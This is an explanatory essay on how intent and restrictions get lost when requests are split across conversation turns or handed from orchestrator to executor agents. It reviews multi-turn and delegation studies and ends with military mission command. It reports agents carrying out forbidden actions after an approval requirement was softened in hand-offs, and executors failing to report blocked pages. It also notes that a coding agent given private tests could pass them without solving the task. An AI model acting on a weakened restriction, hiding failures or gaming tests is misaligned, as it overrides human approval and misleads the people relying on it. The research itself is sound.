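Splitting a request can turn intended recognition into keyhole recognition. The manager wrote a sentence for the orchestrator to understand. The orchestrator then wrote "Delete file 14" for the executor, which can easily recognize the orchestrator's intent. But the manager didn't word that command or choose what to leave out of it. The executor has to infer the manager's purpose from a step that the orchestrator selected without meaning to show why the manager wanted the folder cleared.

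People who are hiding a purpose can make a list of steps misleading. A dishonest manager may leave the command to delete the backups out of the request and have them deleted separately. An observer who noticed that the command was missing would put this manager in the bottom row of the table and lower the probability of a dishonest purpose from 5% to about 1%. Anyone who screens requests for harmful purposes has to allow for steps that were left out deliberately.

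### When the purpose is obvious anyway

Most people would object that purposes are seldom this hard to find. Someone who sees a neighbour carrying boxes into a van, with a "Sold" sign outside the house, can conclude without Bayes' rule that the neighbour is moving. Anscombe also thought that people can often tell what someone intends from what they are doing. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, takes her to mean that a plain description of what a person is doing will usually list intentional actions, most of which are obvious to an onlooker. The circumstances also rule out many purposes. As Millgram notes when discussing her argument, it would be absurd to say that someone chopping vegetables at a kitchen counter was enlisting in the army.

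An executor could rely on the same kind of knowledge. Offices often clear out old folders, and rarely to hide a crime. On the invented figures, an executor that always assumed the manager was tidying would be right 95% of the time without asking anyone.

This strong reply is right about much ordinary work. It holds when the executor can see enough of the situation to rule out other purposes, or when the purposes it can't rule out call for the same action. For example, a manager who wants to impress visitors and one who wants to free up disk space would both want to keep the signed contract, so an executor that finds it can keep it without knowing which manager it is working for.

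The reply is weaker when the executor sees only a single command. We could infer little from the neighbour's boxes without the van and the sign, and "Delete file 14" could be part of hundreds of different jobs. An executor that always assumes the typical purpose, tidying, will also be wrong about all 50 managers who are destroying records. That may be acceptable if a wrong guess only leaves clutter on a drive, but not if it destroys the evidence of a fraud. Honest people can have unusual purposes too. A manager may be clearing the folder because the law requires the firm to erase a client's data. An executor that keeps sole copies, as most managers would want, could then put the firm in breach.

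A sensible person's actions can mislead an observer who has different beliefs about what those actions achieve. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* argues that plan recognition often fails because observers assume that the other person shares their beliefs about this. A manager may ask an agent to empty the bin, believing that the firm's system keeps deleted files for a year. If the agent knows that emptying the bin erases the files at once, it may conclude that the manager wants them gone for good.

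## What happens when one model gets its instructions in pieces

In tests, language models did much worse when they received an instruction bit by bit over a conversation than when they received it in a single message, even though they could still see all the earlier messages. Letting one model see every piece may therefore not be enough to fix the problem of an executor that receives only "Delete file 14" and can't read the rest of the request.

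### Cutting an instruction into shards

The main experiment comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions from standard tests and cut each one into shards, which are short messages that each add one piece of information. In simplified notation, they describe the content of an instruction q as:

content(q) = [main intent, c₁, c₂, … cₘ]

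Each c is a detail the model needs to carry out the task. The "main intent" here is only the stated task, not everything the user wants. Together, the shards must have the same content as q. The first shard must state the task, and the others must make sense in any order. Each shard should be as small as possible and stay close to the original wording.

A language model cut each instruction into shards and reworded them. The researchers then ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of shards and ten times as a shuffled list. They discarded any instruction for which either list scored below 80% of the original's score. Two researchers also reviewed every set of shards they kept.

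One of their examples is a school maths problem about a boy, Jay, making snowballs. The table lists the problem's shards, slightly reworded, with what a careful reader could work out after each one.

| Message | Shard | What the reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is against his sister. | nothing yet |
| 3 | Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour. | nothing without a target |
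| 4 | He wants 60 of them. | 3 hours, if nothing else matters |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes. | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model that answered "3 hours" after message 4 made a reasonable guess, but it has to discard that guess after message 5. Patching the old answer would give 4.2 hours, which is the original three plus 1.2 to replace the 24 snowballs that melted in that time. This is too low because snowballs keep melting while Jay makes the replacements.

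### The same request, delivered in five ways

Laban and colleagues compared five ways of delivering an instruction:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | the original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list |
| SHARDED | at most one new shard per message |
| RECAP | a SHARDED conversation, then a final message repeating every shard |
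| SNOWBALL | one new shard per message, with all the earlier shards repeated |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards and chose which one to reveal next, so it could answer a question from the tested model with the relevant shard. The researchers did not tell the tested model that the information would arrive in pieces. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, and the researchers counted its best answer. A model therefore had several attempts in a SHARDED conversation but only one attempt in a FULL conversation.

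The main experiment used FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED. It covered 15 models and six tasks, with about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL. The average drop was 39% of the FULL score. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models tested, show the pattern:

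| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

### Less reliable more than less able

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task or because it does the task only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N times and gave each run a score Sᵢ from 0 to 100. They then calculated three figures:

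- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only six when it gets it in shards. Its average score falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs are still perfect, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

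The real results were similar. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. When a typical instruction was given in pieces, a model's best and worst runs were about 50 points apart. Removing most of the randomness from models' word choices didn't solve the unreliability, because a small difference in an early reply could change the rest of the conversation.

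Laban and colleagues also varied the number of pieces, cutting each of 31 instructions into one to eight shards and testing GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one shard, 49 with two and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability levelled off after three shards, better than it fits GPT-4o. The first cut still caused the largest increase in GPT-4o's unreliability, but these instructions were more complex than average, which may have made that increase unusually large.

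### What the CONCAT score shows

When a model received all the shards in one list, it did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the request could still be recovered from the shards. By the end of a failed SHARDED conversation, the model had received the same shards but didn't act on them correctly. It failed because of how it used the shards as they arrived over time.

The researchers had partly guaranteed the high CONCAT score by discarding instructions that lost more than a fifth of their score when split. This makes the comparison with SHARDED fairer, but the experiment can't show how often splitting preserves a request in ordinary use, where an orchestrator doesn't normally test its commands in thirty trials before sending them.

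Other systems lose more when a request is reworded. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, using the same three conditions and 750 questions that require combining several facts. For some systems, much of the loss appeared between FULL and CONCAT, neither of which involves a conversation.

### How the models went wrong

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and identified four:

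- Models answered too early. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations in which the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.
- They relied too much on their earlier answers. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the one before, as if the model were adding to an old answer instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer than in FULL.
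- They neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of citations were to the last batch and only 8% each to the second and third.
- They wrote too much. On five of the six tasks, scores were lower when replies were longer, perhaps because long replies contain more assumptions that the model later treats as facts.

These patterns in logs don't prove what caused the failures, because conversations with early answers may also have involved harder problems. RECAP provides more direct evidence. Its last message contained every shard, as the CONCAT message did, and said that the model's earlier solutions were wrong. On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in SHARDED, 76.6 in RECAP and 90.9 in CONCAT. Repeating every shard at the end recovered about half the loss, but GPT-4o still did worse than it did without the earlier conversation. It averaged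 only 65.3 in SNOWBALL, which repeated the shards throughout. Telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification raised its average by about one point.

This scoring did not penalize the models for a wrong early answer if a later one was right. But when an agent acts on an early message, a later one may come too late to prevent harm. If the manager writes "Clear out the old project folder" and adds "but keep anything signed" a minute later, the agent may already have deleted a signed contract.

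### The limits of a simulated user

Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem. Their simulated user states the task at the start, never changes its mind or gives up, and has supplied every necessary detail by the end. Real users are less thorough, and in a study the researchers cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time.

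In other ways the simulated user is harder to work with than a person. It reveals one small fact at a time and rarely corrects a wrong assumption. Someone who knew about the melting snowballs and saw the answer "3 hours" would probably object at once. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research showing that simulated users are too cooperative and that switching simulators changes how often agents succeed. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the models, but a poor estimate of how often real conversations fail.

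### Newer models

All 15 of those models are now out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including several newer ones, on 414 of the same instructions in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026). The average score was 91.7% when the instruction came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. The table shows three of the newer models, with the single-message score before the arrow.

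| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Maths | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 | 98 → 56 |
| Database queries | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 | 93 → 36 |
| Tool calls | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 38 |

The gap has nearly closed for programming, perhaps because developers now train models on long coding conversations, but it remains large elsewhere. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Laban and colleagues, because Chen, Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply. On tool calls, this might penalise a model that had already written the earlier calls and answered the last message with only the newest one.

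*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found a similar split between tasks. Its simulated users revealed details gradually, revised some of them and moved on to a related task. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%. Three other models scored zero on the repairs when the request changed along the way. Several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their allowance of tool calls, mostly by searching through files. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, though the scoring left out some evidence from earlier turns and may have exaggerated the drop.

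Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested conversations in which a user suggests a change and then drops it. In one example, a customer buying four bags proposes buying two, then decides to stay with four, so the correct total doesn't change. The average score fell from 55.4% to 47.4% when the conversation included a rejected change, and many of the new wrong answers were based on the rejected detail. Even two harmless clarifying messages lowered the average to 51%. If a manager wrote "Should the contracts go too? No, leave them", a model with this weakness might delete the contracts anyway.

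### A different diagnosis

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between how users express their intent and how models read it. On their account, a model trained to be helpful has good reason to answer early, based on what a typical user would want. It goes wrong when this particular user wanted something else. They divide performance into two parts:

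P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intent and R is the response. P(I | C) is inference, the probability that the model reads the conversation as expressing that intent. P(R | I) is execution, the probability that it gives that response once the intent is clear. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each possible intent and sums the results. Suppose a model completes clearly stated tasks 95% of the time but infers the right task only 60% of the time, and never succeeds by accident after misreading the task. It then succeeds 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the time, even though its ability to do the task hasn't changed.

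This is a useful way to describe the problem, and it fits the finding that aptitude fell only slightly. But Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training can't close the gap, because users leave out critical details and the missing information is "simply absent" from the conversation.

That is true in the middle of a conversation. After message 4, nothing tells the model that Jay's snowballs melt. But it doesn't explain failure after the last message, because by then the model has received every shard, and CONCAT shows that the shards are enough. In terms of entropy, which measures how uncertain a perfect reader would be about the intent:

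H(I | shards, replies) ≤ H(I | shards)

Adding the model's own replies to the shards can't make a perfect reader less certain on average, so if a model becomes more confused, the cause is how it reads the conversation. Liu and colleagues nearly accept this later in the paper, where they write that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user means them to apply. Their claim that information is missing better fits a different problem, in which users never state a requirement.

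In the results they reanalysed, models kept about 61% of their FULL scores and lost 39%. The share kept varied by model, from about 50% to 66%. They nevertheless say that performance drops by a constant 60% or so across models, and they take this as a sign of a limit that scale can't overcome.

Their remedy worked well, although their argument for it is less convincing. They added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model to answer. To guide the mediator, they had another model compare failed conversations with successful single-message versions and write down general rules. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with full instructions, 48.5% with shards, and 72.6% with shards and a mediator. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator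 raised it to 73.9%. One of the mediator's rules was to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. If that rule accounts for much of the gain, the model's own earlier replies caused a large part of the drop in scores.

### Removing the model's own answers

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

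This small average combines large gains and large losses. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier draft may contain work worth keeping. To check whether the gain came only from shorter conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On a sample of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with this padding and 0.069 without it.

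Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had several chances to improve and repeated runs didn't always give the same result. The experiment also kept the user's messages fixed, but a real user might have written something else after reading a different reply.

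In ordinary chats, models may need their old replies less. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing those replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of later answers while using about an eighth of the context. But 36.4% of the follow-up messages in those chats made sense on their own, which shards are designed not to do. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condensed both sides of the conversation and cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats. Scores on the sharded maths problems rose only from 83.5% to 84.8%, so shortening the history reduced computing but did little to recover the user's intent.

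### Training a model to wait

If a model can solve a problem in one message, it already has the skill it needs and may only have to learn to use it in a conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models on this basis, in two stages:

1. The model studies example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details or waits, and answers only when it has everything.
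2. One copy of the model, the student, works through the shards and writes its own replies along the way. Another copy, the teacher, sees all the shards in one message. Training pushes the student's word-by-word predictions for the final answer towards the teacher's.

The teacher needs no extra knowledge, because both copies have the same facts by the end. On sharded maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its original CONCAT score of 71.5%. The first stage alone raised it only to 55.6%, so learning to wait was not enough. Across five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. After a little more training on answer format, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

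These results are strong evidence that training can solve the problem, but the models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and the simulated user was cooperative. In a preliminary test with one model, the gain persisted when the user gave false values and later corrected them. For users who change their minds, Chen, Chen and colleagues used a similar method in which the teacher sees only the requirements still in force. This method raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points across four models.

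### Carrying a short memory

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, replaced the growing conversation with a note of at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. At each turn the model receives the question q, its current note m and the new shard s, and rewrites the note. At the end it answers from the question and the final note alone:

mₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | q, mₜ, sₜ)

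answer ~ π(· | q, m_K)

Here π is the model and K is the number of shards. The researchers rewarded the model only for correct final answers, so it had to learn what to write down through trial and error. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 19.9% to 79.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 37.0% to 87.7% for one with 4 billion. The starting scores come from models that had not been trained to keep such notes, so part of the gain comes from learning the format.

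A second comparison avoids that problem. Luo and colleagues trained other copies of the models on full conversation histories, then tested both these and the models trained to keep notes with the full history. The note-keeping models did 15 to 36 percentage points better. Deciding what to keep seems to have taught them to combine pieces of information, and the skill carried over when they no longer had to take notes.

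This setup was easier than the original experiment in one important way, because the models saw the question again with every shard, which made clear what the new information was for. In a SHARDED conversation, the user states the task only once, at the start, and the model has to keep applying it to whatever comes next.

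## Commands passed from one agent to another

Unlike a model that loses track of a request during a conversation, an executor usually can't look back at the user's messages, because it receives only what the orchestrator wrote about the request.

### What an executor receives

In a common arrangement described in Anthropic's developer documentation, an executor, or "subagent", normally starts with none of the earlier conversation. The orchestrator can pass it only one piece of text, so that text has to include any file path, error message or decision the executor needs. The executor returns only its final message, which the orchestrator may shorten before the user reads it. The exception is a fork, an executor that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

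Some systems let the orchestrator attach more context. In the mathematical project described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), executors can't see the orchestrator's conversation, but they may receive background notes that the orchestrator chooses, such as a list of statements already known to be false. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that an orchestrator and an executor communicate in ordinary language, not through a form with required fields, so a correct brief depends on how well the orchestrator writes.

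### One request, three hand-offs

Suppose the tidy manager adds a limit to the original request, and the orchestrator uses a second agent to plan the work. The table shows the request at each step down to the executor and back.

| Message | Purpose | Limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: "Clear out the old project folder before the auditors come on Monday. Don't delete anything signed unless legal agrees." | hinted at | covers every signed file | legal decides |
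| Orchestrator to planner: "Empty the folder by nine on Monday. File 14 is signed, so get approval before deleting it." | missing | covers only file 14 | anyone might approve |
| Planner to executor: "Delete files 1 to 40. Approval for file 14 is pending." | missing | now only a remark | unclear |
| Executor to planner: "All 40 files deleted." | missing | missing | missing |

Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before it, but the executor deletes a signed contract that nobody in the legal department has seen.

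A command looks the same whether or not its sender had the right to give it, so authority is easy to overlook. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes unconditional delegation from delegation that holds only under certain conditions, until a certain time or for a certain number of hand-offs. The manager's permission had a condition, but the command "Delete files 1 to 40" leaves it out. An executor's own permission setting doesn't always protect against this, because it has no effect if the orchestrator is running in one of several more permissive modes, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

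A hand-off can go wrong in three ways:

- In a misreading, the orchestrator has the wrong idea of what the user wants, or never finds out.
- In an omission, the orchestrator knows what the user wants but leaves part of it out of the brief or weakens it.
- In an execution error, the brief is right and the executor still gets the job wrong.

Omissions from a brief are the clearest sign of a loss caused by splitting, because they happen only when one agent briefs another. An agent working alone can also misread a request or carry it out badly.

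### When the orchestrator has the wrong idea

Delegation can still make misreadings more harmful. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for sets of separate facts, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator without web access wrote questions for executors running the same model, and either had to delegate every item or could answer some from memory. The table shows the average share of correct answers for facts from before and after the models' training data ended.

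| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |

The drop occurred partly because orchestrators added details of their own. When GPT-5 needed the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told an executor to find the year of a Lord Huron song with that title. The executor followed the command and correctly gave the song's year, 2015, so the user got a wrong answer.

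GPT-5 often specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else. For the newer books, this detail was right in only 4% to 6% of the delegated questions that included it, compared with 63% when GPT-5 added it to its own first search. A single agent that guesses wrong still has the user's request when the search results come in, but an executor doesn't. In one case, GPT-5 sent an executor to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The 2026 novel of that name appeared three times in the executor's search results, but it still answered 1913.

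These models are now old, and there were only 20 sets of newer books. The comparison was fair to delegation in one respect, because the executors together could run more searches than the single agent. But each executor could run only two, while the single agent could use most of its searches on a difficult item.

An orchestrator can also fail to ask the user for details it needs. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build AI agents for simulated business customers, who revealed details only when asked. An orchestrator interviewed the customer and then briefed a coding agent. In 25 failures, the finished product used the wrong field names in its replies. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never obtained the right names, so a perfect hand-off would not have helped.

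### When the orchestrator knows but doesn't pass it on

Srivastava and colleagues also found a clear case of omission. In three of their seven tasks, the product had to read an attached file from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions included this name, but the coding agent saw only what the orchestrator wrote in each call. In 29 of 292 builds, the name never reached the coding agent. All 29 were among the 126 that handled attachments, and 24 were in a single task, checking documents for breaches of company policy.

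In one of these, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three other field names, and the product never received the contract it was supposed to check. That build scored 0.37, while another whose coding agent was told to decode the "file data" scored 0.50. Across the document-checking task, builds that lost the field name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Part of that gap is probably due to differences between the models, because the weaker ones lost the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 attachment builds, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none.

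A restriction can stay in a hand-off but no longer be presented as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied office tasks in which one action was forbidden until somebody approved it. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, a reviewing agent had correctly identified the restriction. A model then wrote a hand-off, and an executor that couldn't see the original policy chose what to do. In one example, a company was not allowed to send out a document without a security review. The hand-off mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor asked to send the document.

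The researchers used five kinds of rewording: summarising, repeating that the risk is low, fitting the restriction into an existing plan, leaving the approval to the next agent, and citing a similar past case. The table shows an example of each, along with the unchanged restriction and a milder form of summarising.

| Hand-off | Restriction preserved | Weakened or lost | Executor chose the forbidden action |
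|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on unchanged | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised several times | 3% | 97% | 32% |
| Summarised in a fixed format | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 24% | 76% | 33% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 33% | 65% | 29% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 23% | 77% | 61% |
| Similar past case cited | 62% | 38% | 24% |

Repeated summarising damaged the restriction most often, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A message such as "Approval for file 14 is pending" may be worse than no mention of approval at all, if the executor assumes someone else is handling it.

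These figures don't measure how often agents weaken restrictions in ordinary work, because the researchers set up each rewording deliberately and told executors to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them. Results also varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 mini weakened the restriction in 23% of its runs but never chose the forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on weakened it in 65% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 58%. In a smaller test closer to everyday use, a single light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of 48 runs and never led to the forbidden action. A hand-off the researchers call normal, with two rounds of summarising, weakened it in every run and led to the forbidden action in 54%.

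Giving every agent all the information would prevent omissions, but it would also give each agent a lot of irrelevant text and might reveal things it shouldn't know. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 33 models could choose what each agent needs. Each of 110 scenarios listed two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, including one that no role needed. Models either assigned the pieces to roles or wrote the briefs. They passed a scenario only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else. The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 31.4%.

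This standard is very strict. With four roles and ten pieces of information, a model makes 40 choices, so one that got each choice right 98% of the time would pass only about 45% of such scenarios. The scoring program also looked for distinctive phrases, so it may have failed some good paraphrases. A more telling result is that models left out background information shared by several roles for between 12% and 45% of the agents that needed it, depending on the scenario type and the role. The user's purpose is often background of this kind. It belongs to no particular agent's job, so an orchestrator that sorts information by job can easily leave it out for every agent.

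Models also gave agents an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario that weren't meant for them. Some of these mistakes matter. For example, a coding agent that receives the private tests can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. But *PerspectiveGap* counts any extra information as an error, even though knowing a little more about the user's situation may help an executor do a better job.

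### When the executor has the information and still errs

Executors caused few of the failures in these experiments. The orchestrator had passed the field names to the coding agent in just six of the 25 failures over reply fields, and in some of those six it did so only after the code was finished. When Sun, Wang and colleagues passed on the restriction unchanged, no executor chose the forbidden action.

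The researchers also repaired 64 damaged hand-offs to see what an executor needs. They ran each hand-off through two executors, then restored four facts: that the agent must stop, what approval is missing, who can give it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero, and executors recognised the restriction in 99% of cases, up from 6%.

In a related test with newly written hand-offs, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the fact that an approval was missing reduced them to 73%. Telling an executor about a problem may therefore not be enough to make it wait. Instructing executors to check for authorisation before acting also reduced forbidden actions on the same 64 damaged hand-offs to 2%. But this didn't repair the hand-offs, so the next agent to read them would receive the same weakened restriction.

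### What gets lost on the way back

Executors also need to report problems back to the orchestrator, and Stojanovska and colleagues found that they often didn't. In one case, an orchestrator told an executor to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The executor didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate.

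An orchestrator may also reject a correct answer. One executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but its orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and judged the answer wrong. This happened with fewer than 1% of correct answers, and orchestrators more often repeated the request.

When GPT-5 had to delegate, telling executors to report inaccessible pages raised its score on recent growth figures from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored as a single agent. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS's score from 73% to 64%.

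### What each study can detect

The studies could detect different kinds of failure, so a low count in one study doesn't always mean that a failure is rare.

| Study | Misreading | Omission | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | yes, if the orchestrator never obtained a field name | yes, for field names only | yes, for field names only |
| *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* | no, because every run starts from a correct reading | yes | yes, by passing on or restoring the full restriction |
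| *PerspectiveGap* | no, because the scenario supplies all the facts | yes | no, because no executor runs |
| Stojanovska and colleagues | yes, by comparing the question with the user's request | partly, because the requests were simple | partly, from records of executors' searches |

None of these experiments removed a user's purpose and measured the effect. Field names, approvals and release years are much easier to check.

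### What delegation is good for

Delegation loses information, but it also has benefits besides speed and security. Anthropic notes that executors can have specialised instructions and that their intermediate work stays out of the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that if test logs and search notes fill the conversation in which the user set out the requirements, the model can lose track of them. Delegation may therefore protect the user's intent in the orchestrator's context even as it removes that intent from the executor's.

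*OrchBench* (2026) supports this for jobs too large for one context. It simulated jobs with different limits on how much text an agent could hold. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams of agents scored 0.302 higher on quality than a single agent. At 128,000 tokens the advantage was 0.007, and it came entirely from the largest jobs, which had 100 subtasks.

Whether delegation helps with realistic office work depends on the model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 tasks, with and without the option to delegate. With specialised executors available, Kimi K3's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. Qwen 3.8 Max's success rate rose by as much, but its cost increased by $1 per task. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it.

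The researchers found many cases in which executors helped by saving the main agent from reading long material or by working in parallel. But in 305 of the 625 cases where the delegating setup did better, the main agent had done everything itself, so some of the apparent gain from delegation came from something else, perhaps the different instructions.

Specialised roles can also make a model more thorough. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined why GPT-5.5 answered questions about data better with an orchestrator than as a single agent. The orchestrator used 4 to 16 times as many model calls, but giving a single agent extra resources, or forcing it to look something up, produced only a small part of the gain. On one set of questions, 98% of the orchestrated runs used the web, compared with 5% of the runs in which a single agent had to look something up.

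Other studies found a small benefit or none. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), separating planning from execution raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 6.8 points on one business platform, mostly through gains on harder tasks, but slightly lowered it on another. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that a single agent did about as well on machine-learning projects as agents that delegated or worked in parallel.

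### Splitting or poor briefing?

Most losses in these experiments came from poor briefing. Restrictions survived when the hand-off stated them in full, and the strongest models never lost the field name. *AOrchestra* (2026) offers a more direct comparison because it changed only the context the executors received. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Context given to executors | Easiest tasks | Middle | Hardest |
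|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the command | 89% | 81% | 75% |
| Everything the orchestrator had | 95% | 78% | 75% |
| What the orchestrator selected | 100% | 89% | 75% |

The work was split in all three cases, and a well-chosen brief did best or tied for best at every level. The differences probably amount to only a few tasks, so they are at most suggestive, but they fit the idea that an executor needs the right context more than it needs the full context.

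Yet splitting makes poor briefing possible. Srivastava and colleagues ran three of their models, including two that had lost the field name, in systems where one agent could both read the specification and write the code. All of those builds read the attachment.

Some losses would remain even with a skilled orchestrator. Sending back the executor's full record would show the orchestrator every failed search, but, as Stojanovska and colleagues note, it would also bring back the long context that delegation was supposed to avoid. Information can also be lost on the way to the executor, because the orchestrator usually writes the brief before anyone has opened the files and so can't mention, for example, that file 14 is a signed contract. The executor will ask about the contract only if something in the brief suggests that a signature matters.

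## Keeping the purpose attached to the command

Armies had to split intent into orders long before software did. A general can't direct every company, so officers at each level turn the general's aim into narrower orders for the level below. By the time a company acts, the situation may have changed and headquarters may be out of reach, so the captain may have to decide from the order alone. Many armies therefore want orders to include the reason for the task.

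### Orders that give a reason

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain to hold after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave the details to their subordinates. This method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". According to the US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012, since replaced), the central idea of the method was to understand and achieve the broader purpose of a task.

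The American version is called mission command. Under the US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), an order states who must do what, when and where, with particular emphasis on why, and leaves the unit to decide how. Bray's *Its About the Mission* quotes the US forces' joint definition of a mission, which begins "The task, together with the purpose". By that definition, "Delete file 14" is only a task because it doesn't include a purpose.

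Commanders also write a short statement of intent for the whole operation. It can include the operation's purpose, the whole force's key tasks, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. The US Army advises that a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

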